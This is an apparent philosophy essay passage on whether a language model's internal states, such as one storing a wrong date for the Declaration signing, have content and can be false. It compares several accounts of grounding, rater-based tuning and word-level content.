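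The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having content and lacking it, when pre-training accounts for most of what is impressive about these models. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is different from having content, since many simple organisms have states with content. This is a good reply, but the objection is more awkward for D. If pre-training had already produced D and tuning left it almost unchanged, it seems strange that tuning could have changed what D was about. A defender can point out that this happens in evolution, where feathers that first spread because they kept animals warm could later persist because they helped the animals fly.

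Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the surprising consequence that two models with identical weights can differ in grounding. If pre-training alone, by an extraordinary coincidence, gave one model the same weights that another reached through pre-training and tuning, the states that tuning grounded in the second model would lack grounding in the first. Both models could therefore give the same wrong date through the same state, but only the second would have made an error about the signing.

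The exception would be if pre-training had already grounded that state, which they think may happen in limited areas. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A network that stores one date for the signing can use it to predict many sentences, including ones that give the interval since the vote, and needs much less storage than a network that memorises each sentence. Their clearest evidence is Othello-GPT, whose internal record of the board affects which moves it predicts. But the moves in a legal game of Othello always fit the actual board, whereas writers often get dates wrong. The date that best predicts their sentences is the one the writers believe, so on this argument D's content is closer to "the date that writers give for the signing".

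Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, has referential grounding, because the matching task sets no standard of success beyond the match. This seems too strict. The duck counter's training also rewarded only agreement with labels, but ducks were the reason that responding to outlines produced that agreement. Elephants are likewise part of the reason that captions mentioning elephants go with certain photographs. By the same reasoning, pre-training could ground a language model's states in anything that writers generally describe correctly. D would be an exception because in that case the writers were wrong.

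Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that having a robot body doesn't guarantee grounding either. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken request into simple steps for a robot, but nobody retrains the model when the robot fails, so the robot's movements don't give the model's states new functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent systems such as Gemini Robotics, whose training links images and language to successful actions.

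### What raters reward

The simplified example assumes that judges can recognise the truth. In practice, they reward what seems true to them. Reward models commonly use the formula

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If 80 per cent of raters prefer "4 July" to "2 August", the scores fit their choices best when the false answer is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher. The training then favours the answer that most raters believe, and the actual date of the signing doesn't enter the calculation.

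One might conclude that the model's function is only to please raters. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one true and one false answer, and always choose the one that seems true to them. If they pick the true answer in 900 cases, truth explains 900 of their choices, but seeming true explains all 1,000. The duck counter was the opposite case, because its labels followed the ducks whenever a duck appeared without the outline or the outline appeared without a duck.

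Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes the related objection that a frog whose detector keeps misfiring goes hungry whatever anyone thinks, whereas a language model gets its connection with the world from human raters. Cojocariu goes further and argues that grounding comes from an organism's experience of things, such as a child's encounters with cats before she knows the word "cat". But the contrast with the frog is a problem even for someone who doesn't accept that view, because a language model can be rewarded for the sort of answer that should count as a failure.

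The best reply explains why answers seem true to the raters. They prefer the answer that Paris is the capital of France because it is, and they learned this through books, teachers or visits. The fact about Paris therefore helps explain why tuning kept the state behind that answer. This is harder to say of D, because the raters preferred "4 July" although it was wrong. A defender could say that D gets its function from a general way of storing dates, which tuning favoured because it usually produced correct ones. A false date can get its content from a general rule that usually works, as a honeybee's dance at a new angle does. Similarly, we say that a pupil taught one wrong date has a false belief about history, not a true belief about the teacher.

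This reply depends on the raters usually knowing the answers or checking them. Where they do neither and prefer a confident tone, the tuning doesn't favour states that carry information about the subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where the tuning has emphasised accuracy. The problem is likely to grow as models answer more questions that raters can't check.

*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, a 2025 conference paper, gives some indirect evidence about how far training has made models' internal states reflect truth. It reports that these states often don't clearly separate true output from made-up output, and attributes this to training for fluent language over factual accuracy. Its remedy is to add a small vector to the model's activity, which researchers first train on a few examples labelled for truth. The vector makes the separation clearer without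 changing the model's weights. The need for this vector suggests that ordinary training hasn't produced a clear general signal of truth, but D could still have the function of storing one particular date. A better test of the objection would compare two models, one tuned by raters who check their facts and one by raters who don't, on questions where the popular answer is false.

### Contents about words

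If neither training nor tuning connects D with the signing itself, D may be about language. Mallory's account of word embeddings supports this, because on that account their descriptive contents concern the contexts in which words occur. If we extend the account to D, its content is roughly that "4 July 1776" occurs in texts about the signing, which is true because many writers put the words together. D would be wrong if it linked the signing with a date that writers hardly ever gave.

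Patrick Butlin reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about GPT-3, an earlier language model from OpenAI. He argues that what a system represents depends on the information it needs for its task, and GPT-3's task was to continue texts in a likely way. It could output the statement that Richard I was king of England immediately before John. It might have done so because it represented the succession, or only because it represented that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. Butlin prefers the second explanation, partly because he expects such a model to repeat common misconceptions. The Declaration's date is one example.

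This reason isn't decisive, since people also repeat common misconceptions even though their beliefs aren't about sentences. Butlin's argument from the model's task is stronger, but it assumes that a system with a linguistic task needs to represent only linguistic facts. Othello-GPT suggests otherwise, because its task was also to continue a sequence, and it did this by keeping track of a board.

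Butlin allows that chatbots with practical jobs may represent much more. He imagines one that asks patients about their symptoms and recommends treatment. Its recommendations will tend to be good only if it correctly represents the symptoms themselves, such as rashes and not just the word "rash". To have concepts of such things, it must also be able to recombine its representations. If it can represent a red calf and a swollen ankle, it should also be able to represent a swollen calf and a red ankle.

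Such a chatbot has never felt a headache, but Butlin thinks it can still have the concept. He relies on *social externalism*, the view that the content of a person's concept often depends on how her community uses the corresponding word, even if she understands it imperfectly. For example, someone who knows little about Leibniz can still follow what experts say about him. On this view, the chatbot's lack of experience is an extreme case of incomplete understanding.

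For Butlin, a system has a function only if that function guided how someone made or modified it, so using GPT-3 as a history tutor would not give it the function of a tutor. Engineers tune today's assistants, unlike GPT-3, to answer questions accurately. By his standard, such an assistant could have states about the signing, and D could then be false about it.

### Sentences in a shared language

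Grindrod thinks we should ask whether a language model's words meet the conditions for linguistic content, rather than whether the model meets the conditions for mental content, as other philosophers do. The conditions for linguistic content are easier for a newcomer to meet, because it can use a language that already exists. He draws on Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes people who know a name's bearer from those who pick up the name from others. A model could belong to the second group. He also draws on Millikan's theory of language, according to which words have functions because speakers keep copying them for their effects on hearers.

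On this approach, the model's answer is a false statement about the signing, just as it would be if a person had written it. This explains why we can correct a chatbot without first studying its internal states. But the approach leaves open whether D is false, because a sentence can get its meaning from a language even if nothing inside the system that produced it has that meaning.

Goldstein and Levinstein also consider internal states. They argue that language models meet key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation, but they are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require. These theories can all allow D to have content but differ on what that content is. An informational theory based on the best correlation favours the date that writers usually give, which makes D correct. A teleosemantic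 theory can make D false if tuning favoured true answers. On a structural theory, states represent things because the relations between the states match the relations between the things. A model that put the signing too early on an internal timeline of events would be wrong in the way that a map is wrong if it puts a town on the wrong side of a river.

### An invented delegate and a lucky guess

These views differ on two further answers. In the first case, the user makes up a delegate, Ezekiel Thornbury, and the model answers that he signed on 2 August. In the second, the user asks for the birthday of a real but obscure delegate about whom the model has learned nothing, and it guesses 12 April, which happens to be right.

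| View | The false date | The invented delegate | The lucky birthday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, if tuning rewarded truth | Error about the signing | Error about who signed | No error, but success is accidental |
| Mallory | No error, as writers often give this date | Error about texts, if the state links the name with the signing | No content about the birthday |
| Butlin, pure language model | No error about history | No error about history | No content about the birthday |
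| Butlin, chatbot with the right job | Error about the signing | Error about who signed | No error, but success is accidental |
| Grindrod | The sentence is false | The name has no bearer | The sentence is true |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Depends on the theory | Depends on the theory | Depends on the theory |

The invented delegate is hard to classify because there is nobody for the model to be wrong about. If the content is "he signed on 2 August", it picks nobody out, as when a short circuit sets off the duck counter over empty water. But if a state treats the name as one of the 56 on the document, it misrepresents a real document. A state that marks the name as familiar might also be false, but about what the model has learned. On Grindrod's approach, the sentence is also faulty, but whether it is false or expresses no complete claim depends on one's theory of empty names.

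The model's lucky guess at the delegate's birthday resembles the case of the duck asleep behind the decoy. The model would have given the same date if the delegate had been born in June, so the internal state that produced the answer carries no information about his birthday. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, that state could still be about the birthday if it belongs to a general system for storing dates. The state would then be true without having performed its function. If it doesn't belong to such a system, the model's sentence is true but the state is not.

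A chatbot that searches the web might store 2 August in its weights as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, but answer 4 July because it is repeating a page it has just retrieved. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such systems belongs to the original model, to its temporary state or to the model and its tools together, and suggest that different parts may get their content in different ways. If so, the date stored in the weights could be true while the temporary state that copied the page was false.
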